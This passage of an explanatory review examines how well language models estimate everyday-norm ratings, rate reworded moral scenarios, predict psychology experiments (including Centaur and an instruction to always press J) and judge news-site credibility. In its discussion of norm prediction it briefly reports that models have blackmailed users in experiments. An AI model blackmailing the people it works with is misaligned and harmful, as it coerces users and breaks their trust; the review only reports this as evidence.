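| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. People could give only whole numbers, while the average is usually a fraction, so Strimling and colleagues also rounded the models' estimates. With rounded estimates, GPT-4.5 beat 553 of the 555 participants.

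The reported R², the square of the correlation between a model's estimates and the human averages, was 0.89 for GPT-4.5, 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for Claude. GPT-5's estimates therefore correlated slightly more strongly with the human averages than GPT-4.5's did, although GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to those averages.

Claude's answers clustered on a few values, such as 1.25, 2.35 and 7.85, as if it were sorting the scenarios into about seven grades. Without rounding, it still beat 98% of people. So a rater can get a very good score on this test with only a rough sense of where each scenario falls on the scale.

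### Where the models went wrong

GPT-4.5's largest errors show what it had failed to learn. The table gives the raters' average for six of the ten scenarios GPT-4.5 predicted worst, and how far each model's estimate was above or below that average.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
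| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | +3.19 | +2.22 | −1.20 | +3.07 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

The largest error was GPT-4.5's rating for waving to a friend in one's own room. The other three models' ratings were close to the human one. Perhaps GPT-4.5 gave a low rating because the scene is odd, since a person in their own room often has nobody to wave to.

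The three scenarios about reading were set in class, in church and on a downtown sidewalk. People rated reading most appropriate in class and least appropriate on the sidewalk, but GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini all rated it most appropriate on the sidewalk. The models seem to have rated the scenarios as if the person were reading a novel, which is rude while a priest or a teacher is talking and harmless on the street. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the human raters thought of people reading hymns or scripture in church, and reading a textbook in class would be a similar case.

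A program with a fixed score for each word would not make these errors. "Read" averages 5.28 across all the situations, so such a program would have been off by only 1.15 points for reading in church, much less than GPT-4.5 was. GPT-4.5 adjusted its estimate to the place but judged the wrong activity. Nobody tested whether "reading a hymn book in church" would have corrected the estimate. GPT-5 did rank the sidewalk last, as people did, so a model can learn this from text.

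Strimling and colleagues think the models rated mumbling at the movies too harshly because they were influenced by the negative sound of the word "mumbling" and didn't account for it being the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The human ratings don't really support this. Mumbling averages 4.58 across all situations and 4.00 at the movies, so people consider a cinema a slightly worse place than usual to mumble. A simpler explanation is that the models overestimated how strict people are about noise during a film. Strimling and colleagues' explanation for kissing at the movies is more convincing. They suggest that couples in books and films often kiss in cinemas, and that the people sitting behind them are rarely mentioned.

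On six of GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, all four models erred in the same direction. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini) and averaged about 0.5. A little of this correlation comes from noise in the human averages, which have a typical standard error of 0.32 points. If an average happens to be too low, every model will seem to have guessed too high. But this noise would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the shared error must come from the models. They learned from much the same text, which gives them similar misleading impressions of settings such as cinemas.

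### Estimating an average and giving a judgement

People rated how appropriate a scenario seemed to them, whereas the models estimated the average of people's ratings. A rater can therefore be far from the average without being wrong. When raters split into two camps, a model can get a perfect score by answering halfway between them, even if nobody gave that rating.

The survey's standard errors indicate roughly how large this handicap was. A standard error is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number, so with 40 to 50 ratings and a standard error of 0.32, the standard deviation must be a little over 2 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a typical rater is 1.6 to 1.8 points from the average. Averaging several raters shrinks the error, and the mean of six or seven would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5. That is still impressive for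 one model, though it sounds less startling than beating all 555 people.

Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, by contrast, considers the comparison with language models unfairly favourable to humans, because what people typically say defines the right answer. People as a group do have this advantage, since their average can't be wrong, but an individual whose judgements differ from the average doesn't.

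Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people rating appropriateness are mainly estimating a shared standard, as the model is, rather than stating their personal taste. Someone who loves singing can still give singing in an elevator a low rating, because the question is about what people generally accept there. On their view, some raters estimate that standard badly.

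The reply is plausible but incomplete, because some of the 2-point spread surely comes from people who know what others think and disagree with it. The ratings don't show how much. Predicting a judgement also differs from making it, however the predictions are scored. An anthropologist may predict exactly which acts a village will condemn without condemning any of them, and a model that estimates an average may likewise have no view of its own. Accurate predictions also don't show that the model would follow the norms it predicts. Häggström points out that models which have blackmailed users in experiments were almost certainly aware that this breaks social norms.

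The objection matters less for the narrower question of what a model's ratings track. To estimate the average rating well across 555 different combinations, a model has to pick up most of what influenced the raters, whether or not the same things would influence the model.

### People estimate the average too

A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gave 320 people the same task as six models, which was to estimate the American averages for the 555 scenarios. The models' estimates were still much better than the average person's. People often chose one end of the scale or the other, as if they had been asked whether the behaviour was right or wrong.

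This greatly weakens the objection about different tasks. It also somewhat supports the reply by Strimling and colleagues, because people seem to approach the two questions fairly similarly.

The extreme answers suggest another reason for the models' lead. An average hardly ever falls at the very end of a scale, because a few people usually dissent. If 80% of people rated shouting in church 0 and the other 20% rated it 5, the average would be 1. Someone who knows that people disapprove, and answers 0, would be off by a whole point. A model that has learned to keep its estimates away from the ends would do better, but this advantage would come from a pattern in survey averages rather than from better social judgement. Comparing how well each person and each model rank the scenarios would test this explanation. If people ranked them nearly as well as the models did, much of the lead would come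 from differences in how people and models use the scale.

### Why adding more models helps so little

In the follow-up, pooling the human estimates made them much more accurate, while pooling the models' estimates hardly helped. Combining people with models gave the best results. Pooling helps people for the same reason that the median guess of the number of jelly beans in a jar is usually closer than most individual guesses. As *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) explains, people arrive at their guesses in different ways, so their errors cancel. Pooling does not remove errors that everyone shares.

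Suppose that $k$ estimates each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. If the errors average out to zero over all the scenarios, the mean of the estimates has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

With unrelated errors, $\rho$ is 0 and the formula becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The average of four people then has half the error of one person, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. With $\rho$ at 0.5, roughly the figure for the models in the first study, the average of four models has 79% of the error of one. Adding more models never brings this below 71%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared half of the error.

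The same formula shows why it is so useful to combine a model's estimate with people's. If a group's pooled estimate is as accurate as the model's, and their errors are unrelated, averaging the two reduces the error to 71% of the model's alone. Adding an unlimited number of other models would achieve the same reduction. Asking the same model again helps less than adding other models, because the follow-up found that a model's errors are very similar from one run to the next.

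*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with news headlines chosen to bring out bias. Adding more models to a group soon stopped improving its performance, while adding more people to a group continued to help. As mixed groups grew, they eventually outperformed both.

Because the models tend to make the same errors, checking one against another is a weak test of accuracy. If GPT-4.5 and Gemini both predict that Americans don't mind kissing at the movies, this is only weak evidence that Americans don't mind.

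### Had the models seen the answers?

Eriksson and colleagues posted all their data in a public online archive in 2023, well before the four models were released. The models' training data may therefore have included the answers, which would make their accuracy much less interesting.

The errors count against simple recall, since a model that had memorised the ratings would not be 4.70 points out on waving to a friend. Fourteen of the 37 behaviours also come from a similar study published in 1974, so text about how people rate them has had half a century to spread. Yet those fourteen account for eight of GPT-4.5's ten worst errors, though it could conceivably have remembered ratings that are now out of date. Vaguer memory is harder to rule out, because the 2023 article prints each behaviour's average over the 15 situations, and a model that had learned those averages would find the ratings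 for all 555 scenarios easier to predict.

The follow-up used the same scenarios, so it can't settle the matter, but newer ratings could. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and found that the norms differ between societies. Their article came out in October 2025, two months after Strimling and colleagues had finished questioning the models. Asking the same model versions about norms in countries other than the United States would be a much harder test to pass from memory. It would also show whether their predictions reflect how norms vary between societies or are the same for all of them.

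For now, the best evidence about memorisation comes from a different task, predicting the results of experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. The effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The experiments had 469 such effects in total.

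The researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a description of an imaginary participant, the message and the question, and asked it to predict the participant's answer. They repeated this for a range of imaginary participants resembling the American population, then calculated the effects as they would for real people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article on an earlier stage of the work, gives a correlation of 0.85.

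The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't have memorised those results. This shows that a model can predict people's answers without having seen them, although the posted ratings of everyday behaviour may still have helped later models.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predictions were around twice as large as the real effects. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real results, as the invented offensiveness ratings in the first section showed. Bickley also warns that a model can predict how people respond without understanding why, since it may have learned from hundreds of older experiments which kinds of message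 tend to work.

GPT-4 could rely even less on memory for a second set of predictions. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, from August 2026, it predicted the pattern of answers to new questionnaires months before anyone had filled them in. Some of the questionnaires measured traits that GPT-4 had invented from an oven manual.

Models do less well when the material is unfamiliar as well as new. Lehr et al. (2024) found that the ChatGPT of the time could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a model predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in real settings rather than how they answer surveys. It predicted about 78% of the conclusions correctly but failed almost completely on a group that made up 18% of the total. Everyday manners are at the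 easy end of this range. People have written a great deal about how to behave at a job interview, though less about how others in a cinema feel when a couple kisses throughout the film.

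## Moral scenarios reworded to change their meaning

For *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings from earlier studies, which suggested a model might sometimes stand in for human participants.

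The scenarios came from published research, so the model might have memorised them. Dillion and colleagues checked by giving it the opening words of several scenarios and letting it continue. It completed "Person X risked their life rescuing an animal that" with "was stuck in a tree", whereas the animal in the original was trapped in a burning house. The model probably hadn't memorised the scenarios word for word. But people nearly always write about rescuing animals with approval, so a model that connects the phrase with approval will give a good rating without memorising the scenario or working out what happened.

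*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing a few words in 30 of the scenarios to alter their meaning. People rated both the original and edited versions, whereas nobody rated the news comments with "you" removed.

### "To shame him" and "to shave him"

The 374 American participants each rated either the original scenarios or the edited ones. Four models received the same instructions and some example ratings, and answered each question ten times. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model fine-tuned to predict what participants do in psychology experiments. GPT-4o-mini appears as "GPT-4" in the paper's tables, although GPT-4 is a different and much larger model.

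These are the average ratings of five scenarios before and after the edit.

| Scenario and edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the beard off a local elder to **shame** / **shave** him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release **wrongfully** / **rightfully** convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill **stray cats** / **rats** | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
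| Told a shop owner she gave him too **much** / **little** change | 2.85 → 1.32 | 3.85 → 3.78 |
| **Broke** / **took** a wounded combatant's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated shaving an elder almost as harshly as humiliating him. It also gave nearly the top rating to a customer who complains about being short-changed. But it did react to some edits. Its rating for killing rats was 2.37 points higher than for killing stray cats, and its rating for the combatant's hand changed slightly more than people's did. Four of the 30 scenarios account for about half of the total change in its ratings, and its ratings for most of the others hardly changed. On eight scenarios, people's average rating changed sign, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

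| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, edited | Correlation between own original and edited ratings | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The results in the first column, for the original scenarios, show only that the models can tell good acts from bad ones, which they might do from a few familiar phrases. Sixteen of those scenarios describe clearly good acts and fourteen describe clearly bad ones, with nothing in between. A program that gave every good act a 3 and every bad act a −3 would also correlate with people's averages at 0.99.

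### One line or two

Schröder and colleagues also compared how people and models changed their ratings. On a graph of each scenario's edited rating against its original rating, the points would all lie on a diagonal line with a slope of 1 if a rater ignored every edit. The line would be nearly flat if the edits removed whatever had made the acts good or bad. Going by the published averages, the slope is about 0.24 for people and 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

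For Llama and Centaur, the two models closest to people, they used a Chow test, which asks whether one line can describe two groups. It first fits a single line to the human and model points together, and adds up the squared vertical distances of the points from it ($S_1$). Then it fits a separate line to each group and does the same ($S_2$). Separate lines always fit at least as well, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

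$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/2}{S_2/56}$$

The 2 is the number of extra values a second line needs, a slope and an intercept. The 56 is the number of points (30 for people and 30 for the model) minus the four values that describe both lines. $F$ was 5.47 for Llama and 6.36 for Centaur, so fitting one line to both people and the model instead of two increased the squared error by about 20% for Llama and 23% for Centaur. If people and the model followed the same line, an increase this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

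The test shows that the edits affected people and models differently, but it can't show why. A model that interpreted every edit correctly but made unusual moral judgements would also fail.

### Are the edited scenarios a fair test?

Many of the edited scenarios are very odd. In one, a person offers to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog, and in another someone blocks his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. A model might take "dog" for a mistake and rate the sensible version. The instructions warned that surprising words were not errors, but people seem to have missed some of them. They gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which is hard to explain unless some people read "into" as "across".

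If anything, this carelessness makes the models look better. Participants who missed an edit would have given roughly the original rating, as GPT-4o-mini did, so more careful participants would probably have disagreed with it even more. The oddness can't explain everything, because complaining of too little change and campaigning for guilty prisoners aren't strange things to do.

People also disagreed more about the edited scenarios. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 1.58 points on the originals and 2.23 on the edited versions, reaching 2.93 for the rightfully convicted prisoners. But roughly 187 people rated each version, so the average ratings are precise to within a few tenths of a point, and noise in them can't explain why the models' correlations fell so far.

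The single-rater benchmark also allows for disagreement between people, and GPT-4o-mini fails it on the edited scenarios. Its ratings were 0.89 points from people's averages on the original scenarios, which is probably closer than most individuals were, but 2.78 points away on the edited ones. Individual raters must have been closer than that on average, because their average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation, which was 2.23.

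Llama's and Centaur's ratings of the edited scenarios correlated with people's at about 0.6, but a model could score nearly as well without reading the edits, because many acts remained somewhat good or somewhat bad. Centaur's ratings of the *original* scenarios correlated at 0.56 with people's ratings of the edited ones, and seeing the new wording raised this only to 0.61. The figure rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Llama and from 0.52 to 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini. With only 30 scenarios, gains this small could easily be chance. Llama and Centaur did change their ratings by more than a point on average, so many of the edits must have affected them, but they often changed their ratings of different scenarios than people did, or changed them by different amounts.

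The most serious weakness is the choice of models. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model built to be cheap. Nobody seems to have published a retest of these scenarios on 2026 models, which may well distinguish "shave" from "shame", so the results are only weak evidence of what current models would do.

Newer models are not closer to people in every way. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict individual participants' responses in hundreds of experiments. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, improved from one generation to the next. But the later training that turns them into useful assistants made their predictions worse, and this decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small and come mostly from tasks unrelated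 to morality, and predicting a particular person's answer is different from noticing a changed word.

### Similar text and similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues explain the results by how models generalise. A model learns from examples of text, and there is good reason to expect it to work on new text that resembles them. But they argue that this resemblance is between sequences of words, and two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things. Training a model on human-like responses to one scenario therefore does not guarantee a human-like response when a small rewording changes the scenario's meaning. They cite older models that treated "good" and "bad" as near-equivalents, and more recent ones that gave absurd answers to slightly altered stories about false beliefs.

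Researchers who want to simulate participants in a new experiment need this assurance, since there would be little point in running a study whose answer was already in the training data. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a model against human answers in every new application.

The practical advice is sound, but the explanation goes further than the evidence. The lack of a guarantee means only that we can't assume models generalise over meaning, not that they fail to. GPT-4o changed its decisions about identical text when the apparent author changed, and GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished experiments. Similar wording alone doesn't easily explain either result.

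The ratings in this experiment don't follow similarity of wording very closely either. Replacing the single word "broke" with "took" moved GPT-4o-mini's rating by 1.35 points, while replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully" moved it by 0.05. The model might have done better when the edited act was familiar, such as trapping rats or copying a classmate's notes, which moved its rating by 1.43 points. But being short-changed is familiar too, so familiarity is at best a partial explanation.

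Schröder and colleagues also tested only one of the two predictions needed to show that models follow words rather than meaning. They tested whether ratings stay the same when a small change in wording changes a scenario's meaning, but not whether ratings change when quite different words express the same meaning. A model that rated "he shaved the old man's head to humiliate him" about the same as the original would have understood something about the act, even if it also missed the one-letter change from "shaming" to "shaving". Its mistake would then be closer to careless reading than to matching phrases.

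### A high correlation with 52 gaps

A model's predictions can correlate well with people's moral ratings and still be wrong about most scenarios, even when the scenarios haven't been reworded. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from GPT-4o and an older model, text-davinci-003. The correlations were high, but ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations.

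Both can be true because correlation ignores differences of scale. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did and bad acts lower. Ratings of the original scenarios in Schröder and colleagues' experiment were exaggerated in the same way. People gave the good acts an average of 2.99 and the bad ones −2.75, while GPT-4o-mini gave them 3.69 and −3.86. The correlation was still 0.99, even though nearly every rating was too extreme.

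The number of gaps also depends on the number of raters. Averages from a large group are precise, so even a modest difference from the model will be statistically significant. The fifty-two gaps therefore show that the differences are real, but a researcher deciding whether to use the model would also want to know how large they are.

Grizzard and colleagues also found that the models gave many situations the same score. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. In Dillion and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 gave −2.45 both to someone who forgot to turn off the bath water and flooded the house and to someone who had an affair with their best friend's wife. People rated the first act −0.41 and the second −3.40. Errors like this barely affect a correlation over hundreds of scenarios, as long as the model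 rates most of the good acts above the bad ones.

However, the count of 57 values isn't a fair standard for a single rater, who can use at most nine whole numbers from −4 to 4. Using few values also does little harm if they are the right ones, as Claude Sonnet 4's seven or so grades for everyday behaviour showed. The exaggeration seems the more serious fault, though it is easier to correct. A researcher with some human ratings could shrink all of the model's scores towards zero by the same proportion, but the flooded bath and the affair would still have the same score as each other.

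### Centaur and its ten million choices

Centaur should have had an advantage in the rewording experiment, because it was trained to imitate experimental participants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next, and trained the model to predict only the choices. Most of the experiments are about learning, memory and decisions, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, rather than social judgement.

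Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability, $-\ln p$, that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama, and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice about a 64% chance, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

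Centaur also did well on some tasks it had not seen. Its training included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted choices in a magic carpet version of the game better than Llama or a specialised model. It also beat Llama on logical reasoning problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training. They describe Centaur as able to predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

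Psychologists quickly objected to Centaur. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had tested it severely, and that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. According to Science (2025), critics found that it could recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in two tasks from its training, Centaur predicted a person's next choice well but was much worse at producing a realistic series of choices by itself. Predicting is easier because the text includes the person's earlier choices, and people tend to be consistent. The moral ratings don't give a model any earlier answers from a particular participant to continue.

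### An instruction always to press J

The earlier choices could also let Centaur do well without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform specialised models even when the text contained only the history of choices and no task description. For example, if someone has pressed the same button six times in a row, their next press can reasonably be predicted without knowing what the button does.

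Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. One of them is a game in which participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it. In the first condition Liu and Ding removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. In the second they kept only the series of button presses. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order always to output J wherever a choice was due, whatever else the text contained. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes the order as "Please choose option A", which is not the wording in the paper.)

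Centaur did not follow the instruction to press J. Its predictions still fitted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models' did on all four tasks, both with that instruction and with none. Given only the button presses, it did better on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues in the data. They also report that it did best with the original text, so the instructions and context made some difference.

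The order to press J is a weaker test than it appears, because the rest of the text shows a participant who doesn't follow it. A person asked to guess that participant's next choice would see that they had been planting trees by pressing I, and would sensibly ignore the order. Centaur learned only to predict participants. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) similarly argues that every experiment in the collection is the same task for Centaur, which is to continue a story about somebody else. On that view, it is wrong either to expect Centaur to obey an instruction in the story or to describe its success as human-like performance on 160 different tasks.

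Removing the instructions has a similar problem. After a few rounds of trees, gardens and points, a reader could work out most of the rules. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, therefore removed other parts of the text too. They fine-tuned smaller models on the same collection and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each removal:

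$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{score after removal}}{\ln k-\text{score with full text}}$$

$k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the score from guessing at random. $R$ is 1 if the removal leaves the model's score unchanged and 0 if it reduces the model to guessing.

| What remained in the text | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and sentence patterns, with vague words for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
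| Choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, which agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But replacing "a small white triangle" with "a shape", or a number of points with "some points", made them worse than guessing. So on most tasks these models were not just repeating patterns in the choices. Xie and Zhu's finding holds for the two tasks that their study and Oh and Gobet's both used, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

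Part of the loss may instead come from unfamiliar text, which can lead a model to make confident mistakes. The models had never seen sessions full of "some points" during training. A model that does worse than guessing has been misled as well as deprived of information. A model could also use the number of points without understanding the game, since "choose whatever gave the most points last time" would predict many people's choices fairly well.

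### What Centaur's authors have answered

Live Science asked Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, about Liu and Ding's criticism but had received no response when it published its article. The nearest thing to a reply is a result in Binz and colleagues' 2026 study of post-training. They tested Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data and found that it predicted people's behaviour better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is good evidence against the charge that Centaur merely memorised its training experiments. But it doesn't address whether Centaur follows changed instructions, because a model could improve on new tasks while ignoring their instructions.

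All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models predicted choices in the familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Larger models did better on the new experiments, so Centaur, at 70 billion parameters, may generalise better than these models, the largest of which has 14 billion.

A fairer test of instructions would give real participants the strange order, record which buttons they press, and check whether Centaur predicts their choices. Some people would press J every time, and others would continue planting trees. The rewording experiment comes closest to this test, because both people and Centaur responded to the changed text. Centaur's ratings of the edited scenarios correlated at 0.92 with the original Llama's and at 0.61 with people's, so training on ten million human choices had done very little to bring its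 moral ratings closer to human ones.

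## Rating the credibility of news sites

Unlike moral scenarios, news sites have reputations that raters can draw on. Someone can call the *National Enquirer* unreliable without reading it, and so can a language model trained on what people have written about the tabloid. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) argue that models' ratings of news sites often match those of experts but come from a different process. They think the experts apply standards to evidence, while the models probably rely on words and associations learned in training.

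The experts work for NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate thousands of news sites by published criteria. NewsGuard's criteria include whether a site corrects its errors and discloses who owns it.

### Six models and 2,286 homepages

Loru and colleagues downloaded the homepages of English-language news sites, removed the code and menus, and gave the remaining text to six models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. They asked each model whether the site was reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

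The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, where GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These two models seem to have had a low threshold for calling a site unreliable, which makes their agreement on the unreliable sites less impressive. Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades sites high, medium or low, had rated 916 of the same sites. The models were often over 90% accurate on the high and low sites, but GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium sites unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. These are hardly errors, since neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is the correct answer for a medium site.

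Among sites NewsGuard rated reliable, all six models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model may mistake legitimate conservative journalism for conspiracy material with some of the same wording. That would be a surface error much like Claude Haiku's reaction to "you". But an earlier version of their article, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), reports the same tilt when the models had no page to read, so homepage wording can't fully explain it. Right-leaning sites rated reliable might also be closer to the borderline on average. Comparing sites with the same detailed score would show how much of the tilt remains.

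### What a model can tell from the address

In the test without a page, the models saw only each site's web address. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.77, compared with 0.79. With "unreliable" as the label to be detected, the formula for F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of unreliable sites the model catches, $FP$ the number of reliable sites it wrongly flags, and $FN$ the number of unreliable sites it misses. Suppose there are 100 sites of each kind. A model that catches 90 unreliable sites and wrongly flags 20 reliable ones scores 180/210, or 0.86. One that catches 80 and wrongly flags 25 scores 160/205, or 0.78. In this example, having the page prevents 15 errors in 200 sites.

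However, a program that flagged all 200 sites would score 200/300, or 0.67. Giving Gemini the address raises its score 0.11 above that baseline, and adding the page raises it another 0.08, so the page helps nearly as much as the address. The page adds almost nothing to GPT-4o mini's score.

The models must have recalled something about the sites, since an address contains hardly any evidence about the quality of the journalism. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found further signs of this when they asked nine models to rate 7,523 sites by address. The models could decline to rate unfamiliar sites, and did so more often for less popular ones. Five of the nine also mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, an error that opening the page would have revealed.

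The nine models' rankings of the sites they all rated correlated with each other at 0.79 on average, but with the experts' at only 0.50. As with everyday norms, the models seem to share errors as well as knowledge.

The address-only test shows that a model can rate sites from memory, but not that it does so when it can also read the page. A person who knows a newspaper's reputation may still change their mind after reading its articles. Homepages usually include the site's name, so the model could have relied on reputation in the test with the page too. Separating the effects of reputation and content requires changing the name while keeping the article the same.

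### The same article under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how outlets' names affect which articles models choose. It used coverage of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports on the same story. Twelve models chose one of three articles about each event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed many models' choices considerably, and swapping them changed the choices again. Models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The text was the same each time, so the names must have caused the difference.

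The models didn't always recognise an outlet under a different form of its name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other outlets 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% of the time when given the account name @apfactcheck. Most people who knew the organisation would recognise it from either.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, compared how much an outlet's name and an article's evidence influence models' credibility judgements. They made screenshots of articles under the names of eight outlets and showed them to models that can read images. Each article had a well-sourced version, which cited named people and public records, and a suspicious version, which gave the same facts in sensational language and attributed them to anonymous sources. The model then answered whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The table shows the average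 log-odds of a "yes" from one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A positive number means "yes" was more likely than "no".

| | Well-sourced article | Suspicious article |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet, such as Reuters | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Distrusted outlet, such as the *National Enquirer* | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the outlet shifts the model's answer by 5.83 log-odds on average, about 1.8 times as much as changing the evidence (3.25). The model gave a reputable outlet with a suspicious article about an 83% chance of being credible (log-odds of +1.58), but gave a distrusted outlet with a well-sourced article only about a 27% chance.

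Liao and Cao describe this as the model deferring to the outlet over the evidence. But they asked about the *source*, and one badly sourced article is a poor reason to stop trusting Reuters. A careful person might also give more weight to the outlet's record than to a single page. The result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the article itself was well supported.

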